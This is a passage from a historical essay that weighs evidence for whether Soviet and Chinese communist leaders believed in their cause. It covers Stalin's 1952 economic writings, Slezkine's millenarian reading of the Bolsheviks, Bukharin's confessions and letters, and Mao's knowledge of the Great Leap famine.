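Stalin gave his fullest account of the final stage in *Economic Problems of Socialism in the USSR*, which grew out of his comments on a draft textbook. He published it in October 1952, five months before his death. He insisted that economic laws are as objective as the laws of nature, so no government could decree communism. He set three conditions for reaching it. Production had to keep growing, with heavy industry growing fastest. Collective farms had to stop selling their produce and instead exchange it directly for industrial goods under central control. People also needed much more education, which required cutting the working day to six hours and later five, improving housing and at least doubling real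 wages.

Stalin's late writings are probably the best evidence that he still took the promised society seriously. He was 73 and had no rival left who could challenge him on theory, so he could have claimed that communism was close. Instead he set no date and named conditions that the country was plainly far from meeting. It is hard to see why a pure cynic would have done this. The historian Ethan Pollock, whose research Davies and Harris also summarise, thinks these writings came from a real concern about the health of Soviet ideology.

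But two of his three conditions gave the state more to control before anyone received goods according to need. He expected the state to wither away only after socialism had spread to most countries. He wrote that even then a central body would direct the economy on society's behalf, but he did not explain who would choose its members.

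## Revolutionary faith and mass violence among the Bolsheviks

Many of the senior officials who carried out Stalin's policies lived in one apartment block across the river from the Kremlin. In *The House of Government* (2017), Yuri Slezkine draws on their letters and diaries to argue that the Bolsheviks were a sect awaiting the end of the old world. He thinks this faith explains much of their violence, including the violence that killed many of them.

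The first tenants moved in during 1931, and by 1935 the block housed 2,655 people in 505 apartments, according to LSE's *Book Review* (2018). About 700 of them were leaseholders, a large share of whom were Old Bolsheviks. During the purges of the 1930s and 1940s, about 800 people lost their homes there and about 300 died, according to Declad's *The House of Government*.

### What the residents wrote

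*The Good People* (Slezkine, 2020) quotes at length from the diary of Yulia Piatnitskaia. The police arrested her husband, the veteran revolutionary Osip Piatnitsky, in July 1937 and her seventeen-year-old son a few months later. She wrote that she trusted her husband but trusted the "holy work" of Yezhov, the head of the NKVD, even more. In March 1938, reading about the trial of Bukharin and other former leaders, she danced for joy alone in her apartment. She then offered to work for the NKVD. By May she had begun to distrust many of those making the arrests, but still not Yezhov. The police arrested her that October for telling an informer that her husband was innocent, and used the diary against her.

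If she had been writing to impress the police, she would have left out her doubts about them and her faith in her husband, so the diary is strong evidence that she believed in the party. She also badly needed to believe in it, because only an honest investigation could have given her back her family.

Other residents' papers are harder to interpret. Feliks Kon, the 74-year-old head of Soviet radio, told his lover in a letter that he would have killed the accused "with my own hand". He probably meant it, though he knew the police could open his mail. Platon Kerzhentsev, who had just lost his post and was waiting to be arrested, wrote to Molotov to accuse one of the doctors on trial of another killing. A frightened man with no beliefs might have done the same. The diarist Aleksandr Arosev was at a rest home in August 1936 on the day the newspapers printed the death sentences of Zinoviev and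 Kamenev. He wrote that the other guests talked about swimming, tennis and pickles. Their silence about the sentences could have come from fear or conviction.

### From prophecy to purge

Slezkine calls the Bolsheviks millenarian, meaning that they expected the existing order to end violently very soon and be followed by permanent harmony. In *A conversation with Yuri Slezkine*, an interview with Luehrmann and Weir, he insisted that Bolshevism is a form of millenarianism, not merely analogous to it. He put early Christianity, Mormonism, Nazism and the Taiping movement, which fought a civil war in nineteenth-century China, in the same category, but added that these movements need have nothing else in common. He would prefer to drop the word "religion" altogether.

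Slezkine then traces the stages of a failed prophecy. Before 1917 the Bolsheviks waited for the revolution, and in October it seemed to have come. But the workers of other countries did not follow, and in 1921 Lenin had to bring back the market, a retreat Slezkine calls the "Great Disappointment". Believers explained the delay by the failure of revolution abroad, Russia's peculiarities, the stubbornness of evil and the workers' habit of following false gods. From the late 1920s Stalin tried again with forced industrialisation and collective farms, which Slezkine calls the "Second Coming". The promised society still did not arrive, and in the "Last Judgment" of 1937–1938 the party looked for the traitors who had prevented it.

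Slezkine attributes this last step to what he calls a permanent moral panic. In passages quoted by a reviewer for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, he argues that as a sect expects the end more intensely, its enemies appear more implacable, so it needs greater unity and searches more urgently for scapegoats. A few months after Kirov's murder, for example, the censor Boris Volin, another resident, told his staff to examine pictures with a magnifying glass, because enemies had supposedly hidden a skeleton in a painting of Kirov's coffin and a human head among the beans on a tin label.

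Slezkine compares the Terror with the American panic of the 1980s, when people imagined ritual abuse in hundreds of child-care centres. The comparison shows how accusations can multiply even when no crime has occurred, but it weakens his case because most of the Americans involved were not expecting a new world.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that disappointment led to the killing. Economic disappointment was at its worst during the famine of 1932–1933, but the mass shootings came four years later, when food supplies had improved and rationing had ended. Stalin's fear of an internal enemy in a coming war, which Khlevniuk emphasises, explains the timing better. The Bolsheviks had already taken hostages and shot prisoners in 1918, when their hopes of world revolution were high, so they did not need to be disappointed to kill, though disappointment may have made them readier to suspect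 one another.

### How conviction can lead to killing

A believer in a perfect future can justify almost any present harm. Slezkine describes the result as a world in which "whatever is necessary is also desirable". Suppose an official thinks that deporting a million people would raise the chance of ending poverty forever by one percentage point. If he expects ten billion people to benefit eventually, he can count the gain as 100 million people rescued, a hundred times the number he harms. He can justify further deportations by counting more future generations. He need not hate anyone, but he must assume that the deportations help, and nobody alive can check their effect on people born a century later.

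The doctrine of class struggle gave the Bolsheviks a way to choose their victims. In November 1918 Martin Latsis, a senior officer of the Cheka, told interrogators not to look for evidence that a suspect had acted against Soviet power. They should ask about his class, origins, education and profession, and decide his fate by the answers. Lenin called this absurd in an article he left unpublished. Someone judged an enemy on these grounds cannot clear himself by behaving well, and officials have no reason to wait until he does something wrong.

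Certainty also changes how people interpret failure. An official might be 99 per cent sure that collective farms will raise the harvest. He assumes that a bad plan would certainly fail and that a good one could fail only through sabotage, to which he gives a one in ten chance. He therefore starts with a 9.9 per cent chance that the plan is good but sabotaged and a 1 per cent chance that it is bad. If the harvest fails, he will think sabotage about ten times as likely as a bad plan. A colleague who shared his assumptions but gave the plan even odds would conclude that the plan was ten times as likely to be at fault as sabotage.

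The first official reasoned fairly well from his starting assumptions, but he was too sure of them and failed to consider drought and incompetence as explanations. Once he believes in a network of saboteurs, he will expect it to strike again and will hardly count later failures against the plan. Stalin reacted in much this way in 1932, when he treated Ukrainian officials' warnings about the grain quota as a sign of treason.

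### The kulaks and the grain collectors

Collectivisation illustrates all of this. On 30 January 1930 the Politburo approved a plan to eliminate the kulaks as a class, which it expected to include 3 to 5 per cent of peasant households. The police were to send 60,000 men to camps, shooting those they considered most dangerous, and to deport about 150,000 families to remote regions. They soon far exceeded these numbers. The Russian historian Viktor Zemskov, who published the police's own counts, gives about 381,000 families, or 1.8 million people, deported in 1930 and 1931. The police recorded roughly 240,000 deaths in the deportees' settlements during the next two years.

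The deportation of peasant families during collectivisation is only weak evidence of what the Bolshevik leaders believed. The leadership estimated the number of enemies before anyone knew what a particular family had done, and sent small children into exile with their parents, as we would expect of people who believed in class enemies. But the deportations also supplied the collective farms with the families' land and animals, provided labour for logging and mining, and frightened neighbours into joining the farms, all of which a cynical government would have wanted.

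There is better evidence of what the men who collected grain in the villages believed. One of them, Lev Kopelev, later became a scholar of German literature and a dissident. He described the work in his memoir, *The Education of a True Believer*, published in English in 1980. In the winter of 1932–1933 he was twenty and worked for a factory newspaper in Kharkiv, then the capital of Soviet Ukraine. He went with other activists to collect grain from villages that had missed their quotas. They searched houses and barns and emptied families' storage chests while the women and children cried.

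Kopelev told himself that pity was a weakness and that the villagers would live better once the countryside had changed. He blamed their suffering on their own ignorance or on the class enemy. In the spring he saw people dying of hunger, including children with swollen bellies. He wrote that he kept his faith "because I wanted to believe".

Kopelev published this account long after he had lost the faith and served years in Soviet camps, and it does him no credit, so it deserves considerable trust. Still, he may have remembered himself in old age as more sincere than he was, because it is less shameful to have been a believer than a coward or a careerist. If Kopelev was typical, Stalin could get grain out of starving villages partly because young people who were neither cruel nor greedy thought they were doing good. Nobody knows how typical he was. Other collectors took food for themselves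 or feared punishment if they came back with too little.

The officials in Moscow had some of the same evidence close at hand. In the interview *Socialism in one apartment complex* (Slezkine and Tirons), Slezkine said that every family in the House had a maid, typically a peasant girl who had fled collectivisation. The leaseholders could have asked her what was happening in her village.

### What the critics say

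The most thorough criticism comes from David-Fox (2018), in *Bolshevik Millenarianism as Academic Blockbuster*. He would accept a "soft" version of the thesis, which used religious parallels to raise questions about the Bolsheviks. He objects to Slezkine's "hard" version, in which the Bolsheviks were literally another apocalyptic sect and this alone explains the course of Soviet history. That version leaves out the modern state, which Lenin and Stalin both wanted to capture and make far stronger, and the party's worship of machines, numbers and planning.

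Collectivisation supports his argument. Expecting the end of the world does not explain why leaders would decide to deport 3 to 5 per cent of households. For that, they needed statistics, railways, a police force and the habit of governing by target. In 1937 they used the same methods to set a quota of executions for each region. Faith may have persuaded officials that there were enemies to remove, but the state enabled them to remove nearly two million people in two years.

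Erik van Ree raises a different objection, which David-Fox quotes. Van Ree agrees that the final goal was a fantasy resting on faith. But he argues that people had to build the new order in the real world, and that a revolutionary state that ignored evidence would not have survived. He therefore calls the Soviet system a "faith-evidence hybrid".

The record supports van Ree on the means. Lenin gave up War Communism when it threatened to destroy his government, and Stalin temporarily halted forced collectivisation in March 1930. Sects that wait for God to act do not usually make such corrections. But the leaders accepted evidence selectively. They could slow down when a harvest collapsed, but they still blamed the peasants and did not conclude that collective farming was a mistake. Van Ree's hybrid therefore fits the Soviet leaders better than Slezkine's sect does, and it is still consistent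 with their taking failure as proof of sabotage.

Kevin Murphy, the Marxist historian of 1917, is harsher. His Jacobin review, *The Making of the Soviet Ruling Class*, calls Slezkine's portrayal of the Bolsheviks as a sect "a travesty of history". In the passages reprinted in *Yuri Slezkine's The House of Government and the making of the Soviet* (2020), he praises the social history but accuses Slezkine of relying on errors and omissions to trace an unbroken line through Soviet history. Murphy sees in the same material a party apparatus turning itself into a new ruling class. That would explain why officials squeezed the peasants. It explains less well why this class let the police take hundreds of its members from the House of Government, although younger officials did gain their jobs.

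Others doubt that belief came first. In The Immanent Frame's *A religious revolution?* the historian Árpád von Klimó cites Jörg Baberowski's view that extreme violence was an essential part of Bolshevik identity, and adds that such movements often justified their violence afterwards. Efim Shchadenko, a political officer and one of Slezkine's residents, fits this account well. He lost his post at a military academy in 1936 after two commanders, Kork and Tukhachevsky, questioned his sanity. Within a year the police had shot both. Shchadenko wrote to friends about destroying fascist spies without mercy, and told his wife that he felt "vast creative freedom". He may well have believed that his old enemies were traitors, but he would have been glad to see them dead anyway.

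In her review for the London Review of Books, Fitzpatrick says Slezkine has persuaded her to take the Bolsheviks' predictions of total transformation seriously, "up to a point". She still thinks many of them were practical people who expected no such transformation. She can accept Lenin as a millenarian until October 1917, after which responsibility sobered him, but she cannot see his wife, Nadezhda Krupskaya, as one at all.

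### Peaceful prophets and unbelieving killers

Expecting a perfect world is not enough to produce mass killing, since many groups that shared the expectation did not kill. The original "Great Disappointment" came on 22 October 1844, when the American followers of the preacher William Miller waited for Christ to return and he did not appear. Some lost their faith and others founded new churches. Jehovah's Witnesses, whom The New York Review of Books lists among Slezkine's sects, have lived through several failed predictions, including one for 1975. Their leaders expelled dissenters in the years that followed, which resembles the search for unity that Slezkine describes. But Witnesses refuse to bear arms, and in 1951 the Soviet police deported thousands of them to Siberia.

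Jehovah's Witnesses expect God to destroy the old order, whereas the Bolsheviks thought they had to destroy it themselves. Katya Tolstaya, a scholar of religion, argues in The Immanent Frame's *Religion or ideology?* that Slezkine pays too little attention to what believers actually believe. This difference in belief seems a good reason to agree with her.

A closer comparison would be with other Marxists. *Bolshevism as secular religion?*, Luehrmann and Weir's introduction to a forum on the book in The Immanent Frame, suggests comparing the Bolsheviks with the German socialists. Kautsky's German party and the Mensheviks shared the prophecy of a classless society, but neither set up a secret police like the Cheka. The Mensheviks' refusal to take power in 1917 suggests that they disagreed with Lenin about the means and about their own right to rule.

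Governments have also killed on a huge scale without expecting a perfect world. In 1965–1966 the Indonesian army and allied militias killed about half a million people, by common estimates, for being communists or suspected communists. Like the Bolsheviks, the killers chose many of their victims by group membership, but they aimed to destroy a rival and keep the existing order. Eric Lohr, a historian of Russia, makes a related objection in Comment, that Slezkine's argument would fit any extreme movement, including the Nazis. Slezkine accepts this, since he counts the Nazis as millenarians. But widening the category makes it less useful for explaining the Bolsheviks in particular.

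Millenarian faith is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for mass killing, though it can make killing more likely or harder to stop. The Indonesian massacres largely ended within months, once the communist party no longer existed. The Bolsheviks, by contrast, had set themselves a task they could not complete, so they always had more failures to explain and more people to blame. Slezkine's thesis is most useful for explaining why Bolshevik violence continued, and why people like Piatnitskaia and Kopelev went on supporting the party while it ruined their families or starved the villages in front of them.

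It tells us much less about the men who gave the orders. As David-Fox points out, Slezkine mentions Lenin and Stalin often but hardly explains them as members of a sect. Even among those who carried out the Terror, fervent language could accompany deliberate lies. Sergei Mironov, the Western Siberian police chief and a resident of the House, told his officers in 1937 that any hesitation was "tantamount to treason". That June, Yezhov passed Mironov's fabricated evidence to Stalin.

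## The confessions and last letters of the Old Bolsheviks

Between August 1936 and March 1938, 54 people were tried for treason in three public trials in Moscow. They included most of the surviving men who had led the party with Lenin. All 54 confessed, largely to crimes they had not committed. If they confessed out of loyalty, their confessions are some of the strongest evidence that Bolsheviks believed in the cause, because they sacrificed their reputations as well as their lives for it, but if the police forced them to confess, we learn almost nothing about their beliefs.

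### The charges

| Trial | Defendants | Main charges | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1936 | Zinoviev, Kamenev and 14 others | Murdering Kirov and plotting with Trotsky to kill Stalin | 16 shot |
| January 1937 | Georgy Pyatakov, who helped to run heavy industry, the journalist Karl Radek and 15 others | Sabotage, and spying for Germany and Japan | 13 shot, 4 imprisoned |
| March 1938 | Bukharin, the former head of government Alexei Rykov, the diplomat Nikolai Krestinsky, the former police chief Genrikh Yagoda and 17 others | All of these, and planning to break up the Soviet Union | 18 shot, 3 imprisoned |

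According to the last indictment, excerpted in *Bukharin and his Trial* (1938), the accused had promised Ukraine, the Caucasus, Central Asia and the Pacific coast to foreign powers in return for help restoring capitalism. It also alleged that Trotsky had worked for German intelligence since 1921. Time's *Lined With Despair* pointed out that month that in 1921 Trotsky had just won the civil war for the Bolsheviks, and that he ran the Red Army until 1925.

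Some of the testimony was demonstrably false. One defendant testified in 1936 that he had arranged to meet Trotsky's son in 1932 at the Hotel Bristol in Copenhagen, which had closed in 1917. Pyatakov said he had flown to Oslo in December 1935 to see Trotsky, but the airfield's manager said no foreign aircraft had landed there that month. In 1988 the Soviet authorities cleared Bukharin and most of the other defendants. The defendants did have some real secrets, since a few of Trotsky's old supporters had been in touch with him in 1932, but this contact was far less serious than murder and espionage.

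Many of these people had held out in tsarist prisons. The police jailed Bukharin in 1910 and exiled him to the far north, but he escaped abroad. Outsiders wondered why he and the others gave in to Stalin. Under the tsar, a revolutionary who defied the police could count on his comrades' admiration, and his wife and children were usually safe. In 1937, a prisoner's own comrades ran the prisons and also held his family.

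### A last service to the party

Arthur Koestler gave the most famous explanation of the confessions in his novel *Darkness at Noon* (1940). His hero, an Old Bolshevik named Rubashov, has always held that whatever helps the party is right. His interrogators argue that the party now needs him to confess, and he can find no principle on which to refuse. Koestler said he had modelled Rubashov's way of thinking on Bukharin's.

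Real Bolsheviks sometimes spoke of putting the party's judgment above their own. "I know one cannot be right against the Party," Trotsky said in a 1924 speech. Igal Halfin (2007) quotes it in *Individual Truth and Party Truth*, the introduction to his book on the party's oppositions. Twenty years earlier, Trotsky had written "to hell with such 'discipline'" when a majority tried to silence a minority. Pyatakov went further in 1928, when he told Nikolai Valentinov, an old acquaintance, in Paris that a true Bolshevik would call black white, and believe it, if the party required him to.

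Valentinov published this conversation only in 1958, after Pyatakov's trial had made the remark look prophetic, so the wording may not be exact. Pyatakov also had a motive for saying it, since he had just abandoned Trotsky to get back into the party, and his doctrine let him present a humiliating surrender as a kind of heroism. In August 1936, according to Yezhov, he offered to shoot the condemned defendants himself, including his former wife. The police arrested him the next month. He might have made the offer out of devotion or terror.

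Koestler could also point to Bukharin's own explanation. In his last plea, printed in Marxists Internet Archive's *Moscow Trials. The Case of Bukharin*, Bukharin said that he had refused to testify for three months and then asked himself, "If you must die, what are you dying for?" He found nothing worth dying for if he died without repenting. But he was speaking to the judges who were about to sentence him, while the police held his wife and small son.

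Koestler's theory also fails to explain many other confessions. The defendants in March 1938 included three elderly Kremlin doctors, an agronomist and several private secretaries, who had no career of revolutionary self-sacrifice to complete by confessing. They confessed in much the same terms as the Old Bolsheviks, and whatever made the doctors confess could also have made Bukharin confess.

### What Bukharin wrote to different readers

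On 10 December 1937, after nine months in prison, Bukharin wrote Stalin a personal letter, published in French as *Boukharine à Staline* (1937). He gave his word of honour that he was innocent of the crimes he had admitted, and promised not to say so in public. He explained that he had confirmed other people's accusations because otherwise the leaders would have thought he was still fighting them.

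Bukharin then tried to work out what purpose his death might serve. He saw a great and bold idea in a general purge, because war was coming and the country was supposedly moving towards democracy. The purge would remove the guilty, the suspect and those who might become suspect, leaving the leadership completely secure. He wrote that he could bear his fate if Stalin saw things this way, but the thought that Stalin might really believe the charges tormented him. In that case, his false testimony had helped to destroy other people without any higher purpose to excuse it.

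Bukharin ends the letter by asking to die before the trial, or at least to take morphine instead of facing a firing squad, and to say goodbye to his wife and son. If Stalin spares him, he offers to go to America and campaign against Trotsky, leaving his wife behind as a hostage for six months. Failing that, he proposes to spend 25 years in a camp, where he would set up a university and an art gallery.

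Anyone asking for such favours would have professed love for Stalin and the party whether or not he felt it, so these passages are weak evidence. Bukharin's denial of guilt deserves more trust, since he knew it would probably make his position worse. His theory of the purge is harder to explain as flattery, because it amounts to telling Stalin that he was knowingly killing innocent people. A calculating petitioner would more likely have said that the police had deceived Stalin. Bukharin probably half believed the theory, and he had good reason to want it to be true.

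On 13 March 1938, the day of his sentence, Bukharin wrote two appeals for mercy. Grover Furr, an American academic who defends the trials, translated them in *Bukharin's appeals for clemency, March 13 1938* (2010). In the longer one, Bukharin says that he deserves to be shot ten times over and has not a word of protest in his soul. He writes that the old Bukharin is dead and that the new one could live under the name Petrov. He cannot have been telling the truth both here and in December, so neither this appeal nor the December plea is good evidence of what he privately believed.

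Bukharin had been franker before his arrest. In February 1937 he composed a message "to a future generation of party leaders" and made his wife, Anna Larina, memorize it. Marxistarkiv's *Bucharins sista strid*, a Swedish collection of documents from his last years, prints the full text. Bukharin calls the NKVD a hellish machine, staffed by well-paid officials without ideas who served Stalin's "morbid suspiciousness". He denies ever being a traitor and says he has had no disagreement with the party for seven years. He asks the future leaders to clear his name and restore his membership, and tells them that their banner on the road to communism will carry a drop of his blood.

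Stalin was never supposed to see this message, and it would have doomed Bukharin if he had. That makes it much better evidence than the December letter. Larina memorised the text and gave it to a party commission in 1961, after some twenty years of camps and exile, so individual phrases may have changed. Bukharin also wanted Communists to exonerate him, so he would have stressed his loyalty. But he didn't need to defend the early Cheka's harshness towards enemies as justified, and he did. He objected to what Stalin had done with the secret police, but apparently not to the party having one. He also did not appeal to voters or to other socialists. He seems to have lost all trust in Stalin but kept his belief in communism and in the party's right to rule.

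His last surviving letter to Larina, dated 15 January 1938, is similar. The Moscow Times' *Bukharin's Letter from the Grave* reports that he told her to be like a statue whatever she heard he had said, and to remember that the great accomplishment of the Soviet Union lived on. The police would have read the letter, and they kept it, so it reached her only 54 years later. She thought he had cooperated because he did not want to compromise the country as fascism advanced. In her memoirs, quoted in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Case of Bukharin* (1938), she wrote that one reason was his hope that the idea he had lived for would still triumph. Larina knew him better than any historian can, but she had spent half a century defending him. He admitted in his letter to Stalin that he had raged at Radek for slandering him and had then slandered others, so the newspaper's claim that he never incriminated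 his comrades is too generous.

### Torture, families and promises

Spectators could see the pressure on the defendants most clearly in Krestinsky's case. On 2 March 1938 he told the court that he was not guilty, that he had never been a Trotskyist, and that he still considered himself a party member. Time reported that he said he wanted the truth to reach the heads of the government. The next day he pleaded guilty to everything. *Dramatic Moment* (1938), a news report in New Zealand's Manawatu Standard, quotes his explanation that illness and shame at being in the dock had made him deny his guilt.

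Nobody knows for certain what the police did to Krestinsky that night. The Socialist Party of Great Britain's *Another Russian Sacrificial Feast* repeated a report that they had arrested his wife and brought him face to face with her. In 1956 the former head of the medical unit at Lefortovo prison told investigators that Krestinsky had once come back from an interrogation unconscious, his whole back a single wound. It is hard to see how he could have lost his devotion to the party on 2 March and regained it on 3 March, but threats or violence would easily explain the change.

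Robert Eikhe, the Siberian party chief who had asked Moscow for executions in 1937, described such violence after his own arrest in April 1938. He wrote to Stalin from prison in October 1939, and Khrushchev (1956) read parts of the letter aloud in his secret speech to the party congress. Eikhe wrote that an interrogator named Ushakov had exploited the pain of his broken ribs, which had not healed properly, to make him accuse himself and others, and had suggested or dictated most of the confession. In February 1940, days before police shot him, Eikhe withdrew the confession before a closed court and said he would die believing in the party's policy, as he had all his life.

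Eikhe risked more torture by retracting his confession, so his account of how the police obtained it is strong evidence. His profession of faith is slightly weaker evidence, because he may still have hoped that Stalin would save him. Even so, it is striking that he described what the police had done to him without questioning the policy under which he had asked them to shoot others.

Khrushchev also read out a telegram of January 1939 in which Stalin confirmed that the Central Committee had permitted "physical pressure" since 1937. Khrushchev wanted to blame Stalin and had himself helped to run the purges in Moscow and Ukraine. But his admission was very damaging to his own party, and the telegram survives.

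Interrogators did not need to beat every defendant. Permission to use beatings came after the first trial, and Halfin says only that threats and possibly torture made Zinoviev and Kamenev confess. In his biography of Bukharin, excerpted by Marxistarkiv, Stephen Cohen reports that Bukharin apparently escaped torture and held out for about three months. He gave in around the beginning of June 1937, after his interrogators had threatened to kill his wife, Larina, and their baby son. The threat was believable because the police routinely arrested the wives of "enemies of the people". Although Bukharin cooperated, Larina was sent to the camps, and their son grew up with foster parents and in orphanages.

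Prisoners also hoped for a bargain. Cohen thinks Stalin won his colleagues' consent to the first trial by promising not to execute Zinoviev and Kamenev. Both men wrote notes asking for their lives on the day they were sentenced, and Zinoviev offered to give the rest of his life to "the socialist motherland". The January court then spared Radek and three others, which gave later prisoners some reason to cooperate. Time's *Khrushchev's Denunciation of Stalin* recounts how the police tortured a party member named Rosenblum, then offered him freedom if he would give false testimony in court. In December 1937 Bukharin told Stalin he had little hope left, but he still proposed terms.

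### Resistance in code

Cohen denies that Bukharin really confessed. In his view, Bukharin turned the hearing into a trial of Stalin by accepting general blame while rejecting specific charges. He pleaded guilty to all the crimes of the "bloc", whether or not he had known of them or taken part, which made the plea meaningless. He then denied spying, plotting to kill Lenin in 1918 and taking any part in the murder of Kirov. He said he had never met or heard of five of his supposed fellow conspirators. He also remarked that relying on the confession of the accused was a medieval principle.

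Bukharin's denials in the official transcript are strong evidence against Koestler's theory, because a man who thought the party needed his complete disgrace would have confessed to everything. According to Marxistarkiv, Stalin and the presiding judge corrected the transcript by hand before publication, and they had no reason to add defiance to it. Each denial also put Bukharin's family in danger.

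Cohen is less convincing when he treats the admissions as code. He argues that Bukharin meant the old Bolshevik party by "counter-revolutionary organisation" and legitimate opposition by "conspiracy". This may be right in places, but a historian who can translate every confession into its opposite will find resistance whatever Bukharin said. In his last plea, Bukharin also called Stalin "the hope of the world" and said he was kneeling before the party and the people. He had bargained with the interrogators over the wording for months, and the simplest reading is that he conceded what he had to and kept the few points he could not bear to give up.

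### A language for admitting guilt

The confessions sounded less strange to party members than to foreigners. Halfin shows that Bolsheviks had been writing recantations for years. After each defeat in the 1920s, members of the losing side sent letters regretting their errors, explaining how their thinking had gone wrong and promising to follow the party line. The party judged motives more than acts, and readily forgave a mistake that came from ignorance. A good letter therefore traced the writer's inner fall and recovery. Kamenev and Zinoviev had recanted this way and got back into the party more than once.

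J. Arch Getty and Oleg Naumov make a similar argument in *The Road to Terror* (1999). They describe the apology as a ritual by which a disgraced official confirmed the leaders' authority, and they think Bukharin's colleagues were angry in early 1937 partly because he would not perform it. By then, however, apologising no longer protected anyone. *Extract from J.V. Stalin's presentation (Dec. 1936 CC Plenum)* records Stalin reminding Bukharin that the leadership had wrongly believed Kamenev and Zinoviev when they renounced their mistakes in 1932. Two months later Bukharin said that he would not tell lies about himself, and Molotov answered that this refusal proved he was working for the fascists. The leadership now treated both confession and denial as proof of guilt.

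This explains the style of the confessions and why many Soviet readers believed them. It explains much less about why the defendants confessed. In the letters of the 1920s, people mostly admitted to political shortsightedness, and nobody had to claim to be a spy or a murderer. The police used threats and beatings to get those later confessions.

### The prisoners Stalin did not show

Martemyan Ryutin, a former Moscow party official, wrote a long attack on Stalin in 1932 and circulated it in secret. Stalin reportedly wanted him shot, but others in the Politburo would not yet agree to execute a leading Communist, and he received a long prison sentence. In the autumn of 1936 the police brought him back to Moscow to face new charges. He refused to confess and protested in writing against their methods. A closed court sentenced him to death on 10 January 1937, and he was executed the same day.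 The second public trial opened less than two weeks later, and Ryutin would have been an obvious choice of defendant if he had been willing to confess.

The organisers publicly tried only prisoners they expected to confess, so spectators would have seen every defendant plead guilty even if half of all the imprisoned leaders had held out. According to Cohen, many did hold out and died under torture or were shot. The 54 confessions therefore cannot show that Old Bolsheviks in general were ready to disgrace themselves for the party. Belief in the cause could also be a reason to refuse, since Ryutin had attacked Stalin in the name of Lenin and the revolution.

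Of these explanations, only coercion covers the doctors as well as the revolutionaries, and it also accounts for Krestinsky's overnight reversal. Loyalty probably made it easier for some defendants to give in, and once they had, they could confess in language they already knew. Historians cannot tell how much loyalty contributed in any one case, because the police could also put pressure on every prisoner physically and through his family.

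Stephen Kotkin suggested in *Magnetic Mountain* that belief, suspended disbelief and cynicism existed side by side in almost everyone under Stalin. He was writing about steelworkers, but the description suits Bukharin. In little more than a year, Bukharin called the secret police degenerate, praised the idea behind the purge they were carrying out as great, swore that he was innocent and begged for mercy as a guilty man. Kotkin's view is hard to test, however, because hardly any document could contradict it. It is more informative to look for what Bukharin told every audience. He told Stalin, the court, his wife and the party's future leaders different things about his guilt, but he told all of them that the Soviet cause mattered more than he did.

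## What Mao believed and knew during the Great Leap famine

Stalin had learned of the hunger in Ukraine by the summer of 1932 but misread its cause. Mao Zedong, whose Great Leap Forward led to the largest famine on record, was told by his officials in 1958 that China had more grain than it could eat. Most historians accept that he believed them for a while, but they disagree about when he stopped and whether he then went on taking grain from villages he knew were starving.

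### The harvest that officials invented

In Moscow in November 1957, Khrushchev promised that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States within fifteen years, and Mao replied that China would overtake Britain in the same time. In ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever*, the historian Roderick MacFarquhar finds it ironic that a man Mao later despised as a traitor to Marxism inspired the Leap. In 1958 the party merged about 740,000 collective farms into some 26,000 people's communes. The communes fed their members in mess halls and sent millions of them away to dig reservoirs and smelt steel.

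Officials already knew that urging caution was risky. According to *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China* (2016), Premier Zhou Enlai and other leaders had displeased Mao in 1956 by complaining of a "blind advance" in collectivisation, and Mao made Zhou apologise in 1958. In the meantime, the party had punished more than half a million people as "rightists", many of them for criticisms it had invited.

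Officials then began competing to claim the largest harvests. In June 1958 a collective farm in Xinyang, a prefecture of Henan province, claimed nearly 16 tonnes of wheat per hectare, when the national average was below one tonne. Neighbouring officials claimed records too, because reporting an ordinary harvest now made them look lazy or disloyal. Provincial leaders also hoped for promotion. By September a county in Guangxi was claiming almost 1,000 tonnes of rice per hectare, after officials packed the ripe plants from many fields into one. Nobody in Beijing could correct the totals, because the Leap had also destroyed the statistical system, as Times Higher Education's *Hidden hunger, shameful secrets* points out.

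The state set its grain quotas as a share of these claims. If a commune grew 1,000 tonnes but its leaders claimed 2,000, a quota of 25 per cent would be 500 tonnes, half the actual harvest. Leaders in this position had to either admit they had lied or take the grain from the villagers' food.

The same thing happened nationally. In the table below, the claimed harvests are those the government announced at the time, and the other columns draw on statistics it released in the 1980s. The last column shows the grain left in the countryside per rural resident, including grain the state sold back.

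| Crop of | Harvest claimed (million tonnes) | Harvest later estimated | Taken by the state | Sold back to villages | Exported | Left per villager (kg, unhusked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 375 | 200 | 58.8 | 17.0 | 2.9 | 286 |
| 1959 | 270 | 170 | 67.4 | 19.8 | 4.2 | 223 |
| 1960 | none published | 143.5 | 51.1 | 20.2 | 2.7 | 212 |

Villagers kept about 295 kilograms of grain each in 1957, but only 223 kilograms each from the 1959 crop. If a tenth of the 1959 grain went on seed and animals, and milling removed a quarter of the rest, the average villager had about 410 grams a day, or roughly 1,450 calories. Many had far less, because the shortage was very uneven. *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein 2013), a review of a collection of party documents, gives death rates for 1960 of 68.6 per thousand in Anhui and 12.3 in Shaanxi.

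The state took grain equal to 25 per cent of the announced 1959 harvest, but 40 per cent of the actual one. The grain it exported could have restored the 1957 supply for about 58 million villagers, roughly one in nine. Far more grain went to the cities and state granaries than abroad.

### What Mao learned before Lushan

On 4 August 1958 Mao visited Xushui, a county of 310,000 people in Hebei province. Officials there had brought in about 45,000 tonnes of grain that summer and told him to expect 550,000 more in the autumn. James C. Scott, reviewing two histories of the famine in the London Review of Books, quotes Mao as asking, "What will you do with the extra food?" Mao suggested feeding it to pigs, planting less in future and letting people work half days.

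Mao's delight was probably sincere, even though reporters were following the tour, given what the government did next. In the autumn of 1958 many mess halls let people eat as much as they liked for free, and in 1959 China planted about 9 per cent less land with grain. A ruler who knew that the harvest was ordinary, and who wanted the grain for industry, would hardly have allowed either.

He also seems to have believed that communism was close. Scott reports that Mao was inspired by Engels and by *The Great Harmony*, a utopian work by the Chinese philosopher Kang Youwei, and that in March 1958 he predicted that every trace of the family would eventually disappear. In August the party leaders resolved that communism in China was no longer a remote prospect. Leaders say such things for effect, but providing free meals was expensive, which suggests that the belief was sincere.

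His officials' reports gave Mao some excuse for believing the harvest figures, but he also had reasons to doubt them. He had grown up on a farm. In April 1958, before the communes existed, the Central Committee's office had circulated a summary of telephone reports describing severe food shortages in 16 provinces and regions, and it recorded 795 deaths in part of Gansu. Bernstein traces these shortages to harsh grain collections during the campaign against rightists. The summary did not mention this cause and blamed local officials for failing to uncover the problem.

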